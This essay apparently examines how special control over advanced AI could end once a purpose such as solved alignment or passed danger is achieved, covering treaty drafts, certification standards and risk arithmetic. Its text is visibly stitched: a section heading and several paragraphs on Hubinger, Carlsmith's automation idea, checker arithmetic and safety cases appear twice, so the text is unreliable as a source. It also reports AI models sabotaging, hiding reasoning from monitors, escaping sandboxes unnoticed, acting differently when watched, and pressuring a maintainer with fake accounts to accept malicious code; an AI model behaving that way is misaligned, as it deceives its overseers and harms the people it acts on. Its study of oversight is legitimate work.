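# Ending control over advanced AI when its purpose is achieved: stating the conditions and certifying them

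## What it means for control over AI to end on achievement

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would give one body special powers over it for a limited time. The body might ban everyone from training very large models, or it might build the most capable systems itself and keep competitors out. Proponents expect these powers to lapse once they have served their purpose. An achievement condition is a rule that ends control when a stated result has come about, however long that takes. The result might be technical, such as solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, even when nobody is watching. It might also be the passing of some great danger or, in the most ambitious versions, humanity finishing working out what it wants from the future.

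The steward is whoever holds the special powers, which could be a state, a coalition, a company or a treaty body. The beneficiaries are the people the steward should be acting for. In most proposals, they are all of humanity, and nearly all of them will have had no part in choosing the steward or writing its terms.

### The case for a temporary steward

The simplest proposal is to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to do this. The coalition would prohibit training runs that take more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring.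 They want to gain time, possibly decades, because alignment research is immature and nobody could reverse a failure with superintelligence. The halt has to cover more than one country because a pause by the United States alone would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that a halt would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian rule.

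In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a steward that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. The steward would be a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and its members would ban frontier training outside the project. He wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down during the fastest stretch of AI progress, even if only for a few months at a time. A monopoly would also let the project hold back the most dangerous uses and make it easier to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. MacAskill includes several governments so that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence.

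When a halt ends, the steward lifts a prohibition and developers go back to work, but the end of a monopoly leaves trained models and data centres that somebody has to own.

Rougher versions of the idea reached politics in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders's March bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until there is legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. His September bill, MeriTalk reported, would pause advanced AI until Congress establishes federal safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of several rival companies backed him but didn't help fill in the details. Each "until"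 is an achievement condition, but a vague one. Even if Congress passed a law, for example, people would still argue about whether it safeguards the public.

### Two things called control of AI

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised two worries about control when they addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Altman warned that "We could lose control of the future to AI," and both men asked governments to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). The first worry is about human control over AI systems, meaning whether people can correct them, stop them and count on them to do as intended. The second is about control over other people through the power to decide who may build or use advanced AI. A steward holds this second kind of control, and an ending clause is about giving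 it up.

Control over AI systems and control over AI development are easy to confuse, because success at the first is often the proposed condition for ending the second. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the US government taking direct control of AGI development. One of the first jobs she gives the project is to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans.

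Achieving alignment should end the steward's control, but it also makes that control most valuable. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if alignment is achievable, the first AGI project would by default have ultimate control over how its systems behave. An aligned AGI does what the project's governing board wants, whereas an AGI that ignores instructions gives its owner little power over anyone.

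A steward's control can end while the safeguards on the AI systems stay in place. A government could dissolve a monopoly and still require every developer to be able to shut its models down.

### Other ways for control to end

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an exit can happen either because the agreement has achieved its purpose or because a signatory wants to leave even though it hasn't. Existing treaties mostly provide for the second case.

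A time limit ends control on a set date unless somebody renews it. Anyone with a calendar can check whether the date has passed, but it may fall well before control has achieved its purpose or long after.

Withdrawal releases one member from an arrangement without ending it for the rest. One example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network and the model for MacAskill's project. Its founding text, the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), let any government leave on three months' notice while the others continued.

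Removal for misconduct depends on what the steward or a member has done. Intelsat's governing committee could treat a government as having withdrawn if its representative in the system had lost its rights and still had not paid its debts three months later. If a steward behaves badly while its purpose is far from achieved, the sensible remedy may be to appoint a new one. A steward may also finish its work without any misconduct.

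A treaty can end by consent even if it has not achieved its purpose. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them agree. For a treaty about AI, the parties are the governments that signed it, so beneficiaries elsewhere can neither force it to end nor prevent it from ending.

For a steward's members who want to leave once the danger has gone, general treaty law looks like a poor substitute for a written achievement condition. Article 62 of the same convention lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the parties did not foresee the change. The signatories of an AI halt would have foreseen the solution of alignment, because that is what they were waiting for.

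Meeting a relaxation condition loosens a restriction by one step, such as by raising the permitted size of a training run, and leaves the rest in force. Finke envisions a series of such increases, with full termination as the extreme case.

### The parts of a complete ending clause

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supported building them. These conditions are clear enough for a public statement, but a law would need to define them much more specifically.

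It names two required results but doesn't specify the evidence for them, such as which scientists to survey or which public to poll. Some person or body, the certifier, would have to read that evidence and make a finding with legal or practical effect. The certifier would need a standard of proof, which would settle, for example, whether a 60 per cent majority is a consensus or whether it takes 95. It would also need a burden of proof, which would settle whether those who want control to end must show that the condition holds or the steward must show that it doesn't.

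The default is what happens if the certifier makes no decision, because it has deadlocked, run out of money or never been appointed. It is easy to confuse with the burden of proof, which matters when a certifier has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. Under the statement, the prohibition would presumably continue, since it ends only when both results have come about.

A clause should also specify what the steward hands over and to whom, which requires much more detail for a monopoly than for a halt. It should also state whether control can resume if the finding turns out to be wrong, or if a consensus collapses a year later.

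### MacAskill's interim clause

MacAskill's note ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the note work in progress and warns that it is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but few proposals on this scale include a draft, so this one is useful to compare with the list. The treaty would set up an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AGI had arrived.

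Intelsat began in the same way. Its founders signed terms that they would renegotiate in about five years. Comsat, the American company that managed the network, explained in a newsletter preserved by COMSAT History that the technology was moving quickly and nobody could foresee everything a long-term settlement should take into account.

| Part of the clause | Draft treaty from Forethought | Intelsat's interim terms in the UK Treaty Series |
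|---|---|---|
| Result required | AGI, plus up to five years; 2045 at the latest | A working global system, plus up to one year; 1 January 1969 at the latest |
| Evidence | A definition of AGI, but no tests | None |
| Certifier | An expert committee, if necessary | None, though the fixed date makes one less necessary |
| Standard and burden of proof | Open | Open |
| Default | Open | Interim terms last until definitive ones enter into force |
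| What passes, and to whom | Open | A system open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, with investments protected and a say for every party |
| Resumption | Open | Open |

The trigger in MacAskill's draft treaty combines an achievement condition with a time limit. If AGI arrives before 2040, the trigger comes five years after its arrival; otherwise it comes on a fixed date. The achievement condition doesn't fully match the treaty's purpose, which is to build AGI that is safe, secure and beneficial, because AGI of any kind starts the five-year count.

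The draft doesn't oblige the project to give up its monopoly or its models when the five years are over. Its members have to negotiate new arrangements, which might confirm the old ones. Intelsat's founders allowed for that outcome when they told their committee to consider whether the interim terms should become permanent.

The deadline could shift by more than a decade depending on when the committee decides AGI has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Had the treaty been in force and the committee agreed with Brockman, definitive arrangements would fall due in September 2031. But MacAskill's demanding definition requires AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than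 the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A committee that waited for AI to meet this standard in the last few occupations could let the interim period run to 2045. Much of the committee's evidence, including what the systems cost to run, would come from the project, since members may not train rival models of that kind without the project's approval.

The voting rules make this worse. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and votes are allocated by equity. Major decisions require two-thirds of the vote, and all others require a simple majority. Appointing the expert committee is not listed as a major decision, so on a plain reading the United States could choose the certifier alone.

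Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the other members could not bring the deadline forward against American wishes. They might not be able to stop the United States from pushing it back, either. The draft reserves 23 per cent of the equity for later buyers and gives companies no votes. If none of that 23 per cent is voting, the American share is 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. In the body of the note, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which would prevent the United States from moving the deadline alone, but the treaty text omits this requirement.

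Intelsat's history gives some idea of how much an unstated default matters. Its founders aimed to have definitive terms in force by 1 January 1970. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), talks opened on schedule in early 1969, but the new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. The old terms stayed in force in the meantime. They had given the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at the start and never less than 50.5 per cent, whereas the new ones capped its share at 40 per cent. The delay therefore benefited the United States, which had wanted from the beginning to make the interim period as long as possible. But the United States may not have caused the delay, since three rounds of conferences could account for three years without any stalling.

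Still, the United States did give up its majority, and that is the best evidence in favour of an interim clause. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could sign poor terms and expect to bargain from a better position later. Forethought concedes that this trade may not work for AGI if American dominance grows. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might become a de facto world government, and returning power to anyone else would be, as Forethought puts it, "the project's choice". Five years after AGI could be very late to start negotiating. MacAskill's draft proposals include kill switches and split model weights shared among the founders, which would give the smaller members some leverage if they worked.

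The argument for waiting is that nobody knows how to design a government for a world with AGI, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. This is a fair reason to postpone the design, but a much weaker reason not to set a default, since the drafters could decide today what happens if the talks fail.

### Premature ending and overdue continuation

A certifier can make two mistakes. It can end control before the condition is met (premature ending) or keep control after the condition is met (overdue continuation). Finke notes the second risk for agreements with no exit condition, which may continue even after the dangers of AI have been dealt with.

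The standard of proof balances the risk of ending control too early against the risk of keeping it too long. Suppose the certifier thinks the condition holds with probability p. Let P be the harm from ending control too early, and D the harm from keeping it needlessly until the next review. Ending control now has an expected harm of (1 − p) × P, and waiting has an expected harm of p × D, so ending is better when p is greater than P / (P + D). If a premature ending would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary wait, the certifier should be 90 per cent sure before ending control, and if it would be 99 times as bad, the certifier should be 99 per cent sure.

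For anyone who thinks that misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues do, P is enormous and the required confidence is close to certainty. A power to resume control lowers P and the confidence needed, but only for mistakes that people survive and notice in time. D is harder to see than P, because ending control too early may cause a visible accident, while the harm from needless control is mainly in things that never happened, such as medicines that nobody developed. D can also change from one review to the next, because a steward that has held power for ten years may be harder to remove than one that has held it for two.

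The formula assumes that the certifier counts everyone's losses. The steward itself may lose nothing from another year of control. Its D would then be zero, and the required probability would be 100 per cent.

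## "Alignment is solved" as a condition

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. AISI's tests of three Anthropic models illustrate why one model's good result is weak evidence about another, even from the same developer. Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce output that was misleading when compared with its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these behaviours.

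The best reply to the carry-over argument is that nobody has to certify every future system now. Carlsmith suggests getting safe help from the first superintelligent systems in designing the next ones, or having those systems tell people that they don't know how to go further safely. Each step would then need evidence that carries over only to the next generation. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a talk he gave at Anthropic in April 2025, he says the key question is basically whether people can safely automate alignment research.

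Scher and colleagues are doubtful about using AI to solve alignment. Early systems may be too weak to solve it, stronger ones are more dangerous to build, and either kind may be misaligned. The researchers don't rule out that the approach could work for developers far more careful than today's, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

Suppose checkers have a 1 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw in each generation. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such miss is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. But if each generation of checkers is good enough to halve the risk, starting from 1 per cent, the total stays below 2 per cent however many generations there are. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether checking improves faster than the systems become hard to check.

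Another reply is to require a safety case for every new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Findings about one model then don't have to carry over to the next. I think this is the most practical reply, but it gives up on a final condition for ending control. Somebody must keep the power to block a model whose developer hasn't made the case, so a permanent licensing system would replace a halt or a monopoly.

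## "Alignment is solved" as a condition

To be 90 per cent sure that a condition holds, a certifier has to know what it means. For a single model, alignment has a sensible definition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models before their release, defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have given it (AISI, 2026). But a treaty that ends when alignment is solved concerns more than a single model.

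The claim that alignment is solved might mean one of three things. It might mean that a team has trained one model that behaves well, which is a reason to release that model. It might mean that the team has a method that will keep working for every more capable model anyone builds with it, which would be a reason to end almost any halt, provided that everyone used the method. Or it might mean that the profession has for years found each new alignment problem and fixed it before it did much harm. That record is a reason to trust the same people with the next problem, if it resembles the old ones and leaves them time to fix it.

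### Carlsmith's definition

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets four requirements for a solution. People must have avoided a loss of control, in which rogue AIs (systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended) become the dominant actors on the planet. They must have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. They must have built superintelligent agents. And they must be able to get those agents to do their best work safely.

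This definition cannot serve as the condition for ending a halt, because it requires that somebody has built the agents. Nobody may build superintelligence during the halt, so nobody can solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense until the halt ends, and a treaty that used his wording would make the halt permanent. A monopoly that builds the systems itself could at least meet the condition.

The condition could also stay unmet after people have everything they wanted from solving alignment. Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it (never building superintelligent agents) and from handling it (building them but using them only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions). Either course might deliver the main benefits through narrower AI systems, fast ones that are only somewhat better than human experts, or biologically enhanced humans. If that worked, a steward could truthfully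 report that nobody had solved alignment and keep control without a good reason.

On Carlsmith's definition, a developer may have solved alignment even though a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere or less careful rivals hold most of the power. The definition doesn't depend on who gets the benefits, so a totalitarian regime with a safe, obedient superintelligence would also count as having solved it.

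Carlsmith deliberately keeps politics out of his definition, which he didn't write for a treaty. He also describes five stricter standards that he chooses not to adopt. Anyone who writes "alignment is solved" into a law will have to decide whether to require any of them.

| Standard in Carlsmith | What it requires | Difficulty as a condition for ending control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for, say, the first few decades after superintelligence | Only the passing of those decades could confirm it |
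| Safety at all scales | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI agents possible | It concerns systems that nobody has built |
| Fully competitive safety | The same, while keeping up with extremely incautious rivals | It depends on what safety costs, as well as on whether it works |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever | No date arrives on which anyone can confirm it |
| Complete alignment | AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | Somebody has to know what those values are, or how to find them |

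The most useful standard for ending a monopoly is probably a weaker one, which Carlsmith calls adequately competitive safety. Under this standard, the extra cost of building AI safely must be low enough that competition among actual rivals does not lead to a loss of control. A steward might have an excellent safety method that doubles the cost of training a model, but its competitors could decline to use it once the monopoly ended.

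Requiring complete alignment in a draft condition is risky, because a steward that insisted on it could stay in power for a very long time. Carlsmith doubts that people need complete alignment to get the main benefits of superintelligence.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

Scher and colleagues avoid some of these traps by judging the research field. They write that the conditions for lifting their restrictions "may include" four things:

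- a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. Scher and colleagues do not specify details such as the number of years or which problems count, so a certifier could not apply the list as it stands.

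More precise drafting wouldn't fix one problem with the research record. The halt prohibits the largest training runs and restricts research that would make AI more capable, so researchers would build their record on the models it permits. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. Ten good years on permitted models would show that the field is competent, but researchers would not yet have faced the problems that the halt exists to prevent.

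Individual entries in the record may be less reliable than they look. Finke describes a test by Zou and colleagues in which testers with good incentives tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. Together they spent 3,000 hours on it and often succeeded in some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded in all ten. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A certifier who had read only the first result might have recorded that the system had passed.

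Consensus is a long way off. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. He may be right, though people could agree about the risks and still disagree about the remedies.

The controls on misuse exist because alignment doesn't prevent misuse. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends is more useful to everyone, including criminals.

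The monitored global project would replace one steward with another. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions, and that the project would have to work out when to add restrictions and when to lift them. If the clause also required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out. Scher and colleagues have in effect written conditions for moving from a halt to a monopoly, which would need its own ending clause.

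### The carry-over argument

There is a more general argument that solving alignment cannot be a final condition, however carefully somebody drafts it:

1. The evidence that alignment is solved concerns systems that people have built and tested.
2. Ending control permits people to build stronger systems.
3. Evidence about the tested systems may not carry over to the stronger ones.

If so, the certifier never has the evidence that the decision calls for, because the systems that matter will exist only after the decision.

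Formal guarantees are the main challenge to the claim that the evidence concerns only tested systems, because a mathematical proof can cover untested cases. Finke summarises Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned, write safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, and prove that the algorithms satisfy them. A relaxation condition might require this method to work on a class of AI systems that could yield a large share of AI's economic benefits.

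Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. Even if they are too pessimistic about the proofs, someone still has to write the requirements mathematically, and "do no harm" is not a mathematical statement. A proof also covers only systems built to its specification, so it is a better reason to permit those systems and keep banning others than to end all control.

Whether ending control permits stronger systems depends on which control ends. If a government scraps a limit on training runs without replacing it, developers can build stronger systems. If it triples the limit and then waits to see what happens, the systems will be only somewhat stronger. If the control is one project's monopoly, that project may already have built and tested systems stronger than any its rivals could produce in the first few years after the monopoly ends. The certifier would then have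 evidence about systems of the right capability, but only those the project built, and rivals may use other methods and take less care.

The remaining claim is that evidence may not carry over. This is true of every new aircraft and drug, and regulators approve those anyway. Whether it should block the decision depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, as in the formula P / (P + D) for the confidence a certifier needs. If a mistake could kill everyone, even a small chance that the evidence doesn't carry over is enough, but someone who thinks the worst case is a serious but recoverable accident can accept that chance.

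In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Tests by AISI give some reason to worry about current models too, and show how much models from a single developer can differ. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce output that was misleading compared with its written reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these behaviours.

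The best reply to the carry-over argument is that nobody has to certify every future system now. Carlsmith suggests getting safe help from the first superintelligent systems in designing the next ones, or learning from them that they can't find a safe way to go further. Each step would then need evidence that carries over to just one new generation. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said that whether people can safely automate alignment research is basically the key question.

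Scher and colleagues doubt the plan to have AI systems solve alignment, because early systems may be too weak to do it, stronger ones are more dangerous to build, and either kind may be misaligned. They allow that the plan might work for developers much more cautious than today's, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

If the checkers have a 1 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw at each generation, the chance of at least one fatal miss after ten generations is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. That is close to the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. But if each generation of checkers halves the risk, starting from 1 per cent, the total stays below 2 per cent however many generations there are. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether checking improves faster than the systems become hard to check.

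Another reply relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. If every new model needs its own safety case, findings about one model don't have to hold for the next. This is probably the most practical reply, but it gives up on a condition that would end control for good. Somebody must keep the power to block a model whose developer hasn't made the case, so a permanent licensing system would replace a halt or a monopoly.

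The carry-over argument would also be as strong in the three-hundredth year of a steward's control as in the third. Anyone who accepts it but still wants control to end some day has to name a level of risk at which control will end anyway.

### What testers can check today

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that "Alignment is not solved". It studies monitorability, the extent to which somebody could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or both. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

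*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see steps the model doesn't need to write down. Researchers also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

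In one test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the monitor, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 per cent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse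 by itself.

Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI give part of the explanation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Base models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and later stages of training can give models more control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the team concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It also calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so the carry-over argument also applies to the safety-case reply.

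A halt would slow this decline by keeping models from becoming much more capable. A monopoly that kept building might have lost some of its best means of inspection by the time it had a system worth certifying.

Investigators can also learn from incidents. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It improved its sandboxing and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also investigated how alignment failures had contributed, and Anthropic did its own analysis. An October 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page gives examples of unintended actions the company saw while evaluating Claude and using it internally.

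Examples like these can show that alignment is not solved, since one clear failure is enough. They can also suggest a cause for developers to work on, but they can't show how often such failures happen or that the next model won't fail in a different way.

A test record with no failures would prove less about a model's alignment than a record with failures. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks could fail a thousand times. The bound also applies only to the model tested, in situations like those in the test. AISI cautions that its alignment tests cover a limited number of scenarios, and that models may detect when they are being evaluated.

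### Releasing AI systems from oversight

Solving alignment might also be a reason to end the other kind of control, people's oversight of the AI systems themselves. Once people had shown a system to be trustworthy, they might stop checking its work, or even give up the ability to correct it and shut it down.

Carlsmith notes that some people think of solving alignment as building AI systems to which humanity could happily hand over its role altogether. He doesn't count such a handover as a loss of control if people choose it freely, but his own definition doesn't require it. He imagines people still trying to understand and shape their situation, with honest and extremely capable AI systems as assistants, and he doesn't think anyone yet knows what a good transition looks like.

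The carry-over argument is stronger here. Evidence that a system is trustworthy comes from a period when people were watching it and limiting what it could do, and release changes both. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. Release also increases the harm a system could do. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system that does most of a laboratory's security work is in a better position to sabotage it.

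People could release systems from control gradually, starting with work where mistakes do little harm, and keep making occasional checks. An employer comes to trust new staff in roughly this way, and it works as long as she can change her mind. People can't try out the last step, giving up the power to take control back, before committing to it. If a system always handed back control on request, people would gain little by giving up that power.

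The AI system itself might benefit from the end of control. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, he finds nearly every technique for controlling them ethically disturbing, and he compares the systems to workers without pay, rights or meaningful alternatives. Continuing control after its purpose is achieved would then harm the systems, and they would have no say in when it ended.

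Anyone judging whether an AI is trustworthy needs a standard, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is one. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on the subject. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution, though he speaks only for himself. Several Claude models also contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document, and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the system cards it publishes. The constitution covers the mainline, general-access models. Some specialised models don't fully fit it, so finding the mainline models trustworthy wouldn't establish that those are too.

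Anthropic therefore writes the standard, trains its models to meet it and reports where they fall short. Although this is a reasonable way to improve a product, it is a poor way to decide whether people should stop overseeing it. Outside testers such as AISI could do some of the judging. Other AI systems could also help if people had already found them trustworthy.

A developer could have reasons to end control early or to prolong it. Supervision costs money and customers will pay for agents that work unattended, which favours ending control early. But if AI systems released from control could refuse work or had to be paid for it, the developer would have a reason to keep judging them unready.

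## "The danger has passed" as a condition

People might be safe well before anyone has solved alignment. A steward would have done its job if nobody could build a dangerous AI system, or if defences could stop any that somebody built.

The acute risk period is the time during which whoever works out how to build AGI could destroy the world with it soon afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) works backwards from a good long-run future to explain why this period has to end. In its view, humanity needs a stable period to work out what such a future looks like (similar to Toby Ord's "long reflection"). The acute risk has to end before then, because MIRI expects irreversible decisions made under time pressure to go catastrophically wrong. Ending it requires some risk-mitigating technology, which MIRI thinks would most likely come from a careful project that builds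 an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities and uses it for a small set of engineering tasks.

In this scheme, the full problem of aligning AI systems that act entirely on their own can wait until the stable period. But MIRI doesn't say how anyone would know that the acute risk period was over.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that would settle matters in humanity's favour or drastically improve its chances. In *AGI Ruin*, the test is whether the act prevents any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and he says he chose it to be frank about how frightening these acts are. He argues that no weak act would pass the test, because an AI powerful enough to stop every other AGI project would be too powerful for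 its limitations alone to make it safe.

Inspectors could check an act like this by counting the surviving chips and visiting the factories. They might find that nobody outside the steward's project could train an AGI this year. But people can rebuild factories, so somebody would have to keep destroying chips, and the danger would be held off only while the steward kept its power. A clause that ended control once inspectors made this finding would bring the danger back.

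Other pivotal acts wouldn't remove the danger even for a year. In an example from early discussions of the term, an AI system uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them thousands of years to work on alignment. That would be pivotal because it greatly improves the odds of success, but the researchers could still fail.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that a danger remains if one group builds safe AGI and the world lets other projects carry on. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he argues that the first group should not shut the others down by force. He thinks even intending to do so causes harm. Rivals hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and race harder. Inside the group, people feel pressure to use a powerful technology before competitors can defend themselves. Critch does want humanity to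 be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan this.

His alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Several states and companies would build the parts separately.

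Critch's proposal has an advantage for anyone drafting an ending clause, because no single body both does the work and declares it finished. Inspectors could also count the devices, but finding out whether they would work is much harder. Commenters on the post asked how the system would recognise a rogue AI, how often it would fire by mistake, and whether an AI could hack it. Yudkowsky asked who would be in charge and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. He added that the proposal was too vague for anyone to tell whether it was less frightening than his own.

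That is a fair complaint. Critch deliberately sets aside whether the immune system he proposes would be enough to make humanity safe, which a certifier would have to decide. The system would also have to stay switched on, so control would continue even after the danger had passed.

### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord sets a more demanding standard in *The Precipice* (2020): existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, permanent collapse or inescapable dystopia. A steward that ended every danger from AI and then ruled badly forever would not meet this standard, because its own rule would be one of these catastrophes.

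*What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from the book, gives Ord's calculations. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. The essay adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough, since one in 100 trillion per year would total only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

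Ord's standard was meant for a strategy for humanity, and it suits that better than a treaty. The chance of no catastrophe in two centuries is 98.0 per cent if the risk is constant and 98.1 per cent if it is falling. No certifier could tell these cases apart by waiting, although in the long run catastrophe is nearly certain if the risk is constant and probably won't happen if it is falling.

### What a quiet record proves

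A certifier might decide to wait and see anyway. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. As with a test record that has no failures, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest yearly risk consistent with n years without a catastrophe, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Years without a catastrophe | Yearly risk is below (95 per cent confidence) |
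|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or about 1 per cent per century |

After 20 years without a catastrophe, the certifier still could not rule out a risk high enough to make one more likely than not within the next five years. Lowering the upper bound on the risk to Ord's 1 per cent per century would take more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe.

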